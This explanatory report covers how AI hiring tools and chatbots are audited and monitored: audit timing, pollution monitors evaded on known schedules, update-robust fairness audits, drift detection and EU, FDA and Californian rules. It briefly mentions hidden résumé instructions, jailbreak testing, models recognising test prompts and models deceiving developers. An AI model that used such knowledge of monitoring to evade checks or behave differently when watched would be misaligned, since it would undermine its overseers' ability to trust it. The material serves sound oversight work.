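The best evidence on this comes from air pollution monitoring. Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measure fine particles in the air only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the calendar in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around these sites on every day of the cycle. Since weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, a difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days would suggest that people were responding to the calendar.

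Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a site closed. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, so local governments may have helped create the gap.

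An average gap of 1.6% is small, but a few per cent can decide whether a county near the limit passes. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that measured one day in three. Among the sites with worse air on unmonitored days, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if the measurements had accounted for the difference.

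The inspectors also found a gap of about 4% at sites that were supposed to measure every day, where Zou had found none. They pointed out that local agencies could switch a monitor off when they expected high pollution, but said their results did not show bad intent at any particular site. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the schedule and to use other measurements to look for sites that under-report.

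Measuring every day costs about twice as much as measuring every sixth day. Zou cites 1993 EPA figures that put the yearly cost of a site at about $21,000 for measurements every sixth day and $41,000 for daily measurements. Daily measurement also removes the opportunity to plan around the measurement schedule.

An auditor of a hiring tool can get some of the same benefit without more audits by examining the whole year's decisions instead of testing the tool on one day. The employer would then have to behave well all year to get a good result. This does not work for tests that need live access, such as trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards, because they measure only how the system behaves that day.

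### Random and scheduled audits

Surprise audits are harder to prepare for, but they let violations last longer on average. If audits come at completely random times, T years apart on average, the tool complies for an average of 1/λ years and then stays in violation for an average of T years, until the next audit. The share of time in violation is λT/(1 + λT), which is always higher than with fixed dates because some random audits come too soon after the last one to find much new, while others come after long gaps.

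| Average frequency (λ = 1) | Fixed dates | One random date in each period | Completely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 37% | 40% | 50% |
| Once a quarter | 12% | 13% | 20% |
| Once a month | 4% | 5% | 8% |

Random audits are therefore worthwhile only if they make violations rarer. With four audits a year, completely random timing would have to cut λ from 1 to about 0.5 to do as well as fixed dates. Choosing one random date in each quarter would require a much smaller cut, but an employer audited early in a quarter knows that it won't be audited again until the next quarter.

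In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) worked out the best inspection policy for a regulator who cares about both information and incentives. In their model, a firm's quality switches between high and low at random, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, and inspections reveal its actual quality.

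If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals. Just after an inspection, it already knows the firm's quality, so it makes sense to wait until that knowledge is out of date. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm making an effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection tomorrow however long ago the last one was. A firm that has just passed a scheduled inspection has little reason to make an effort until the next one approaches, while a constant chance of inspection gives it the same reason every day.

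When inspections are meant both to provide information and to give firms incentives, the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. After an inspection, the firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and moves the rest into a pool for random inspection. The holiday shrinks to zero if information has no value in itself. If incentives are a minor problem, the regulator inspects every firm as soon as its holiday ends.

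Whether to audit an AI system on fixed or random dates depends on where violations come from. An employer cannot time a fault on its provider's servers to avoid an audit, so fixed dates work well for such faults. But it can choose when to relax its own filters or skip human review, so random audits are better for checking those. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) draws a related distinction. In its model, an agent works on a project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown, and loses the job if an inspection catches the agent shirking. Periodic inspections are best if the work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Most safety compliance work prevents breakdowns, so the model favours random inspections for it.

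Inspections do not always have to be a surprise, however. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the regulator achieves the highest possible compliance with inspections on fixed dates, because the firm also has an incentive to report its own violations. Inspections stop while a reported violation lasts and resume afterwards. Such an arrangement might suit a company that notices its own faults quickly, but a company that does not look for faults will have nothing to report.

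### Updates that leave the result intact

An audit could also stay valid for a stated set of updates instead of a stated period. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies what an auditor needs to guarantee this. The auditor submits cases to a model and uses the answers to estimate the difference between two groups' selection rates. The company may later switch to any model in a known family that gives the same answers to those cases. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if, for every model the company could switch to, the estimate is within a set error, ε, of that model's true difference.

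An ordinary random sample does not provide this guarantee. Suppose a tool shortlists 100 of 200 women. An auditor checks a random 100 of them, finds that the tool shortlisted 50, and correctly estimates the rate at 50%. If the family of models is flexible enough, the company can then switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 100 women and rejects all the others. The true rate falls to 25%, but repeating the audit on the same women would still give 50%.

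To prevent this, the auditor must choose cases whose answers leave the company little room to change the overall rates. Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that this takes about as many cases as reconstructing the model would. If the company has to keep all those answers the same, the model stays essentially unchanged. The company would also be unable to make improvements, such as a new version that picked better-qualified men and women at the same rates as before. The restriction may be less severe for some families of models, because the auditor needs to determine only the difference between groups, not every decision.

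Ajarra and Basu hold the audit result constant, rather than the individual answers. The company tells the auditor which family of models it may move to, perhaps from a simple formula to a neural network. The auditor estimates the current difference between groups from a sample of decisions, then looks for models in the new family whose difference is within a tolerance ε of that estimate. Ajarra and Basu call these models the "prospect class". The company can switch to any of them without changing the audited property by more than ε, even if decisions about individuals change.

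The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on what Ajarra and Basu call the SP (statistical parity) dimension, where statistical parity means equal selection rates. The dimension measures how many distinct patterns of treatment a family of models can produce between the groups. For instance, a simple two-feature classifier can label three people in eight ways, but Ajarra and Basu count only five distinct patterns between the groups. They prove that the number of decisions needed to find one suitable model grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension divided by ε², so halving the tolerance ε requires about four times as many decisions. The SP dimension is never larger than the usual measure of a family's complexity, so checking fairness should not be harder than learning the whole model. Finding every suitable model is harder, and for large families they estimate what share of the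 models qualify.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on the COMPAS data about US defendants and on a set of student records, replacing a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). With 1,000 labelled decisions, the estimated share of suitable models was within half a percentage point of the true share. The results for fairness itself are less clear, because they write that the error stayed below their tolerance of 0.005 but report errors of about 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students in their summary.

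The guarantee also depends on auditing the same measure that the rule uses. A tool that shortlists 50% of men and 45% of women has a difference of 5 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.90. An update that shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women has the same difference, so it would belong to the prospect class, but its impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The method can be adapted to other measures, so an auditor could avoid this problem by preserving the ratio instead.

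As with any audit, a change in the applicants could still invalidate the result. The company also has to know which models it may switch to. An employer that trains its own screening model can name a family of replacements in advance, but one that rents a language model usually cannot. Ajarra and Basu have not yet tried the method on language models.

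## How continuous monitoring detects change, and where it fails

An employer that cannot predict which model its hiring tool will use next can still watch for signs that the tool has changed. Continuous monitoring can reveal a fault within days, but many steps lie between the system's records and a repair, and a fault can be missed at any of them.

### From a log to a correction

Suppose an employer wants to know how often its tool makes a mistake, such as rejecting an applicant who has every required qualification.

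| Step | What the employer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records each application, the tool's answer, the model's name and the recruiter's decision | Some records are missing or sit in separate systems |
| Sample | Picks cases to review | The sample differs from the full set of cases |
| Label | Asks an expert whether the tool was right | Labels are costly, late or inconsistent |
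| Measure | Calculates the error rate | An average hides a fault that affects one group |
| Test | Checks whether a rise is larger than chance would produce | Repeated tests produce false alarms |
| Alarm | Alerts a person who can act | Nobody responds |
| Investigate | Looks for the cause | Several things changed at once |
| Correct | Repairs the fault and checks the repair | The repair only seems to work |

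Logs are often incomplete. Rao and colleagues, who collected practitioners' views on monitoring for NIST, describe records scattered across a system and employees who use AI services through personal accounts that the employer cannot see. A good log also includes the model name returned with each reply, because it may differ from the name the software requested. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, presents open-source software for experiments on AI agents that records both names, although a match does not prove that the model is unchanged.

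Employers may review only suspicious cases, which distorts the error rate. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 10,000 decisions, and 20% of the flagged decisions and 1% of the others are wrong. The true error rate is 1.95%, but reviewers who check only flagged decisions will find mistakes in about 20% of them. If they check 250 flagged and 250 unflagged decisions, they will still find mistakes in about 10.5%. The employer can correct this by weighting each group's error rate by its share of all decisions (0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%), but only if it recorded how it drew the sample.

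Labels are often the hardest data to get. If the employer wants to know whether the tool picks people who do the job well, it may wait a year for each label, and it will never get one for the applicants it rejected. Hiring more reviewers does not shorten that wait. The usual solution is to track a measure that is available sooner, such as an expert's opinion of the application, and check later whether it agrees with job performance. In medicine, even outcomes that arrive quickly can mislead, because doctors who act on a risk score change the outcome it predicted.

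A language model can label cases cheaply, but an update to that model can look like a change in the hiring tool. The employer can tell the two apart by keeping a few hundred old cases with agreed labels and having the model label them again after each update.

An overall error rate can also hide a fault that affects one group. If a tenth of applicants belong to a group whose error rate rises from 2% to 10%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 2%, the overall rate rises only to 2.8%. Tracking each group separately would reveal the change, but requires enough labels for each group.

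### Why repeated ordinary tests mislead

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when the system hasn't changed. That may be acceptable for a single audit. But an employer that runs twelve independent tests, one a month, has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm during the year. With weekly tests, the chance is 93%.

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeatedly collected a fixed number of cases from loan and census data and tested them, without correcting for the repeated tests. The rate of false alarms rose far above the level they had set.

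The employer can limit false alarms by making each test stricter than the last, but this makes later changes harder to detect. If the significance level starts at 2.5% and halves with each test, the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5%. By the twelfth test, however, the level is about 0.001%, so the test will detect a change only if the change or the sample is very large.

### Adding up the evidence

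The cumulative-sum test, a long-established method in factory quality control, carries evidence forward from one case to the next. Let p₀ be the probability of the latest result at the old error rate, and p₁ its probability at the higher rate that the employer wants to detect. After each labelled case, the employer updates a running total, S:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln(p₁/p₀))

The alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen threshold. S cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results cannot push it so low that a later alarm is delayed.

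Suppose the error rate is normally 2% and the employer wants to detect a rise to 4%. Each mistake adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the total, and each correct decision subtracts 0.0206. While the true rate is 2%, the total tends to drift down by about 0.006 per case, so it keeps returning to zero. Once the rate is 4%, the average change is

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079

With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91, detection takes about 6.91/0.0079, or roughly 870 labelled cases on average. That is about 2 days at 500 labels a day and 17 days at 50. (The simple division overstates the delay by about a tenth, mainly because the total cannot go below zero.)

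| Alarm threshold | Labels needed to detect the rise | Days at 500 labels a day | Days at 50 labels a day | Labels between false alarms, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | 580 | 1.2 | 12 | 19,000 |
| ln 1000 | 870 | 1.7 | 17 | 200,000 |
| ln 10,000 | 1,160 | 2.3 | 23 | 2 million |

Raising the alarm threshold from the lowest setting to the highest doubles the detection delay but makes false alarms about 100 times rarer. At 500 labels a day, the middle threshold gives a false alarm about once every 13 months. Smaller changes take many more labels to detect. A rise to 3% would take about three times as many as a rise to 4%.

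More labels shorten the delay but cost more. If the tool handles 10,000 applicants a day, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% means 200 extra mistakes daily. The employer would make about 350 extra mistakes before the alarm with 500 labels a day, and about 3,500 with 50. At an assumed $2 a label, labelling 500 cases instead of 50 costs $900 more a day, or about $330,000 a year. If such a rise happened once a year, the employer would spend about $105 for each mistake avoided. As with the frequency of audits, an employer that bears little of the harm may choose the slower scheme. A cheaper compromise is to label 50 cases a day normally and 500 a day for a week after any known update, although this doesn't speed up the detection of changes that the provider doesn't disclose.

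### Betting that a system is unfair

Chugg and colleagues use a different method, which they explain through an imaginary sceptic who bets that a model treats two groups differently. The sceptic starts with $1. In each round the auditor looks at the tool's decisions on one man and one woman, counting 1 for a shortlisted applicant and 0 for a rejected one. The sceptic's money changes as follows:

wealth(new) = wealth(old) × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]

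The sceptic chooses the stake, λ, before seeing the results. With λ = 0.2, a round in which the tool shortlists only the man multiplies the money by 1.2, and a round in which it shortlists only the woman multiplies it by 0.8. If the tool shortlists men and women at the same rate, the sceptic can't make money on average, whatever the stakes. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the sceptic *ever* reaches $20 to one in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every decision and stop at any time, and the total risk of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

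Suppose the tool shortlists 50% of men and 40% of women. With the best stake, 0.2 in this case, the sceptic reaches $20 after about 300 pairs. In practice nobody knows the best stake beforehand, so the method adjusts it after each round and takes somewhat longer. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many pairs.

In experiments by Chugg and colleagues, the betting test nearly always found unfairness sooner than ordinary tests with a comparable rate of false alarms. It also works when the model or the population changes partway through. Auditors can sample some groups more heavily than others, as long as they know by how much. Comparing shortlisting rates also needs no expert labels, although the employer must know which group each applicant belongs to.

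The guarantee of eventual detection applies only if the gap persists. If a fault disappears after a week, the sceptic may not have won enough by then to raise an alarm. The basic version also tests for exactly equal rates, so with enough data it will raise an alarm over a gap too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues offer a version that ignores gaps below a chosen tolerance. No version can correct for a log that omits the worst cases.

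### After the alarm

Participants in NIST's workshops complained that the plan for responding to an anomaly found by monitoring was often unclear. Frequent false alarms can add to the problem. An employer that tracks 100 measures, each with one false alarm every 13 months, will get nearly two false alarms a week, and staff may learn to dismiss every alarm.

After an alarm, reviewers could quickly check whether the change is real by labeling 1,000 new cases. They would expect about 20 mistakes if the error rate were still 2%, and about 40 if it had risen to 4%. Treating 30 or more mistakes as confirmation would dismiss about 98% of false alarms and confirm about 95% of real changes. One named person could then have the authority to pause the tool while others look for the cause.

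Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a company correcting a deployed system seldom has time to retrain the whole model. It may instead have to change a prompt, adjust a filter or return to an earlier version, and any of these can introduce a new fault.

### Did the repair work?

The employer can check whether an update made a tool fairer by running the old and new versions on the same labelled cases. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) tested how reliable such paired comparisons are, using simulations in which they knew the true answer.

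Each simulated audit covered ten reporting periods of 1,250 cases each. For both versions, Ceross and Zhu measured the gap between two groups in the true-positive rate, which in hiring would be the share of suitable applicants whom the tool selects. They then averaged the change in the size of the gap. An audit could conclude that the gap had shrunk by more than 0.5 percentage points, grown by more than 0.5 points, or changed by at most 0.5 points. If the uncertainty interval did not fit any of these conclusions, the audit was inconclusive.

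Ceross and Zhu built the intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many new samples from the original one and recalculating the estimate for each to see how much it varies. A percentile interval covers the middle 95% of these new estimates. A basic interval flips the percentile interval around the original estimate. For example, if the estimate is −1.9 and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to 0.6, the basic interval runs from −4.4 to −0.6. Both intervals use the same data and have the same width, but the percentile interval is inconclusive because it includes zero, while the basic interval indicates that the gap has shrunk.

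| Result in 2,000 simulated audits | Percentile | Basic | Basic, with smaller resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change (target 95%) | 92.20% | 84.55% | 78.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 | 508 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 | 64 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 | 1,428 |
| Wrong share of all conclusions | 3.7% | 10.3% | 11.2% |

Switching from percentile to basic intervals produced almost five times as many correct conclusions but 14 times as many wrong ones. In 13 of the 43 wrong conclusions, the audit reported a reduction that had not occurred or was too small to count. A company that wanted good news could choose basic intervals because they more often gave a definite answer, and the width of the intervals would not make readers suspicious. However, the more cautious percentile intervals led to a conclusion in only 4% of audits, even though each audit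 used 12,500 cases, far more than many real employers have.

The table describes one simulated setting, and basic intervals did better than percentile ones in some others. Part of the difficulty is that random variation makes equal rates look unequal. In one example, the original model has no gap and the update creates a 5-point gap. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, chance gives the original model an apparent gap of about 2 points, so the audit will on average find an increase of 3 points instead of 5. Adding more periods narrows the interval but leaves it centered near 3 points.

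The gap between two groups can also shrink while errors become more common in one of them. In a comparison based on US census records, regular updates reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When Ceross and Zhu weighted the records to represent the population, the gap grew by 0.53 points. They therefore recommend reporting each group's results as well as the gap, and deciding how large a change must be to count as meaningful before looking at the data.

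### Has the model behind an interface changed?

Outsiders can send an AI system the same prompts repeatedly and compare the replies. Since replies vary even when nothing has changed, a tester needs several from each date. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 60 of 100 runs in March and 45 of 100 in April. The tester can split all 200 replies at random into two groups of 100, and repeat this many times. The number of "yes" replies in the two groups will differ by 15 or more only about 5% of the time, which is some evidence of a real change. Testing many questions, or repeating the test every month, produces more false alarms, which the tester must allow for.

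Such a test can miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, a tester who sent 100 prompts would have had a 45% chance of missing the faulty servers. A positive result also does not identify the cause, and the detected change may not affect the behaviour that a rule is meant to control.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, looked for changes in what models refuse to discuss. Their system, AI Watchman, repeatedly asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records the refusals. It detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more content about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion, and its refusals returned to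 normal a week later.

The September episode was so short that an annual audit would almost certainly have missed it. But AI Watchman sorts the issues into 52 categories, and if each were tested at the 5% level, two or three would look unusual by chance in every round. Dai and colleagues sensibly treat such findings as leads to investigate. They note that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication at the time. The timing suggests a connection but does not show why the refusals changed.

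### Chatbots in two election seasons

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They collected over 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). The study cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

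Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should stay the same, such as how the election process works, from those whose answers might change with the news. Several of the models had no internet access, so news could not explain changes in their replies. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and tracked how far each day's replies were from the average.

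The replies shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift had a known explanation, a new version of GPT-4o. The shift on 3 September affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the version of Perplexity's model in the study also changed around that date. Two competitors could have changed their models on the same day, but a change in the researchers' own software would produce the same pattern. Sending a few prompts through a separate program would have helped to rule out a software change.

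The set-up caused at least one false pattern. To save money, the researchers cut off replies after 128 tokens (words or word fragments). Many replies from models with internet access ended before they reached the answer, which made them look more alike than they were. The study also left out consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, because of limits on the number of questions and because it was hard to keep earlier chats from influencing later ones, so its results may differ from what most voters saw.

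A much smaller study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), used the consumer versions. Twice a day for 30 days before the US midterm elections, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms. Each day's second run immediately followed the first, with an identical prompt in a new temporary chat, so the difference between them measured ordinary variation.

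For most configurations, scores changed only slightly over the month, but Vasilyev found three changes in the services that were barely visible or invisible to users. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its training cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its scores shifted on the same days. Mistral's scores changed mid-month, along with its interface, and did not return to their earlier level. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. A monthly check could easily have missed both temporary changes.

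The order of the questions also affected the scores, and Vasilyev could separate this effect from real drift only because the two runs on each day used the same order. The study covers one month. It shows that the services changed, but because political judgments have no agreed right answers, it doesn't show whether they became more or less accurate.

Both studies tried to keep personal history out of the replies, but real users often have chatbots that remember them. Hagar tested how such memories affect six models in 3,000 trials, using questions about the 2026 midterms and fixed search results. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.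 A monitor that uses only blank accounts would miss these effects. Testers could add accounts with invented histories, but this would require many more runs.

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for permanent outside monitoring because nobody can later recover what a chatbot would have told users last month. Metaxa helped build AI Watchman and so has an interest in the idea, but the argument is hard to dispute. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that outside measurements cannot prove why a model changed. Investigators usually need the company's records to establish the cause.

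### What to monitor

Error rates and refusals are only part of what a company might track. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories.

| Category | Question | A possible measure for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Qualified applicants rejected |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Failed or delayed requests |
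| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often recruiters override it |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Hidden instructions in résumés that succeed |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Impact ratios and the date of the last audit |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Applicants whom many employers reject using the same tool |

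A tool can do well in one category and badly in another. If recruiters stopped reading applications and accepted every recommendation, the error rate in the first row might not change. Workshop participants gave human factors more attention than they get in published research, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. The last category is the hardest for one company to measure, because an employer can't see where else an applicant was rejected.

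### Privacy, incentives and trust

Practitioners also described obstacles that better statistics would not remove. Some organisations lack the experts to decide what to monitor, and one participant said approval for even low-risk user studies can take months. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and companies that release products quickly gain a competitive advantage. Asking users for feedback is cheaper, but participants expected that most users would ignore pop-up surveys and that those who responded would mainly be unhappy.

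Detailed logs make faults easier to investigate, but even without names, the times and details of someone's activity may be enough to identify them. A company can reduce this risk by letting a few authorised reviewers label cases, deleting the text afterwards and sharing only totals. It then loses some ability to investigate later, as Anthropic found when privacy rules kept its engineers from seeing conversations that had gone wrong. Artificial test prompts avoid the privacy problem, but a model may recognise them as tests.

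The most serious objection is that companies mostly monitor themselves. Even where a law requires monitoring after release, the provider usually collects the evidence. One workshop participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

An outside auditor can check a company's labels without repeating all the work. Suppose the true error rate is 4%, but the company's reviewers miss half of the mistakes and report 2%. An auditor who relabels a random 150 of the cases the company marked as correct has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. This works only if the company has not left cases out of the log. To test for that, the auditor can submit applications under invented names and later look for them in the log.

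## How laws and AI companies combine audits with monitoring

An outside auditor can relabel a company's cases or search its logs only if the company agrees or a law requires it. Several laws and voluntary schemes now combine audits with monitoring, and most use more than one trigger for review. Under EU law, for example, the supplier of a hiring tool will have to assess it before selling it and again after a major change, monitor it in use, and report serious incidents.

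| What prompts the check | Example | Who collects the evidence | Who sees it | Who can order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | New York City's yearly audit of hiring tools | An auditor the employer hires | The public, if the employer posts a summary | Nobody, if the only fault is a poor ratio |
| The calendar | Six-monthly reports on the most capable models, under an EU code | The developer | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission |
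| A change | New assessment of a "high-risk" system under the EU AI Act | The supplier, or an outside body for some products | National authorities, on request | National authorities |
| A change | Update to a medical device beyond what the US regulator approved | The manufacturer | The regulator | The regulator |
| An incident | Report of a critical safety incident in California | The developer | A state emergency office | Nobody directly, but the attorney general can sue for penalties |
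| A continuous measure | Monitoring of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act | The supplier, partly from customers' data | The supplier, and national authorities on request | National authorities |
| Standing access | Outside assessors working inside Anthropic | The assessors | Anthropic, and the public after redactions | Only Anthropic |

Regulators who can order a correction rely mostly on evidence that companies collect about themselves. New York's auditors and the outside assessors working inside Anthropic provide independent evidence, but they cannot make anyone change a system.

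### Changes that require a new assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of hiring tools can do this assessment without an outside auditor.

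A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. For example, a provider might document that it will retrain its screener every month and release only versions with impact ratios above 0.85. A retrained version that meets this condition would need no new assessment. Using the screener to choose employees for dismissal would need one, because that is a new purpose. An employer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's legal duties.

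The rule is harder to apply to a screener that runs on another company's language model, which that company may change without notice. Even a provider that learns of a change must compare the screener's behaviour before and after to tell whether the change affected compliance. Applying the rule therefore often depends on monitoring, even though the legal trigger is a change.

These rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become harder than expected because technical standards and national governments'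 preparations were late.

The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents are in Chapter IX, so their start date is formally unchanged. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are defined in the postponed sections. A provider of hiring tools therefore probably has no enforceable duty to monitor them until December 2027.

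### Monitoring in use and reporting incidents

*Post-market monitoring* is a provider's legal duty to collect and review evidence on a product after its release. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write a monitoring plan before launch, gather performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and check whether the system still complies. Customers such as employers must also monitor how the system works and tell the provider about risks. The Act leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider, so one company might track impact ratios every week while another reads complaints twice a year.

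Several laws and codes also set deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities |
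| EU code, most powerful general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious security breaches such as theft of a model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, injury after loss of control or theft of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
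| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The 15-day reporting period starts only when the company learns of an incident or has grounds to believe one has occurred. In Austin, cameras had filmed Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses for weeks before anyone checked the footage. A 15-day deadline would not have shortened that delay. Incident reporting therefore works best when companies must also look for incidents.

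The 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban applies even to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must include correcting misuse that people observe or report, so the ban partly works as a monitoring rule. A provider could comply at launch and break the law later by ignoring reports, even if it had not changed the system. White & Case note that the AI Office also gained power over AI systems built into very large online platforms, which would probably include Grok on X.

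### General-purpose models after release

The AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to keep assessing a model's most serious risks after release, using evidence such as user feedback, incident reports and tests by outside evaluators. It must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model for these assessments.

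The code requires the developer to send the AI Office a report on each model that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think that this explanation no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new abilities or a safeguard has failed. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. These regular updates are a backstop in case the developer misses or ignores a change.

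The developer must also make somebody responsible for assuring the board that its risk management works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to internal auditors who report directly to the board. It cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would fall behind by about three releases. More frequent audits would keep up better but take more of the developers' and safety teams' time.

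### Approving future updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to seek permission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. AI software can improve with every batch of new data, so a manufacturer might have to apply many times. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes planned changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

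According to FDA guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes each change. The second sets out the method, including the data for retraining, the tests the new version must pass, and how the manufacturer will release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a plan covers software that finds signs of stroke on brain scans. The manufacturer wants to extend it to scanners from another company and promises to release a new version only if it detects at least 90% of strokes on a fresh set of scans from both kinds of scanner. The manufacturer can immediately release a version that passes this test. If it also wants the software to look for tumours, it must apply again, because the FDA did not approve that use.

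If the plan's test allowed each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could reduce detection from 92% to 87% without any of them failing. A fixed minimum of 90% would prevent this. But the manufacturer must also keep using new test scans, because repeated attempts to pass the same test can produce software that does well only on that test.

Change control plans cover changes the manufacturer makes, so they do not protect patients if a hospital's patient population or scanners change while the software stays the same. The FDA is less definite about monitoring for such changes. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested that applications for AI devices include a plan for monitoring performance in use. In September 2025, it asked the public how best to measure AI devices'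 performance in practice, including which signs of decline should prompt a response, but said the request set no new requirements.

Chen, Teng and colleagues attributed few recalls of AI devices to later software changes, so controlling updates alone would probably not prevent most recalls. But recalls may understate the problem, because a gradual loss of accuracy may never lead to one.

### California and New York

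California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. For models that only their own staff use, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

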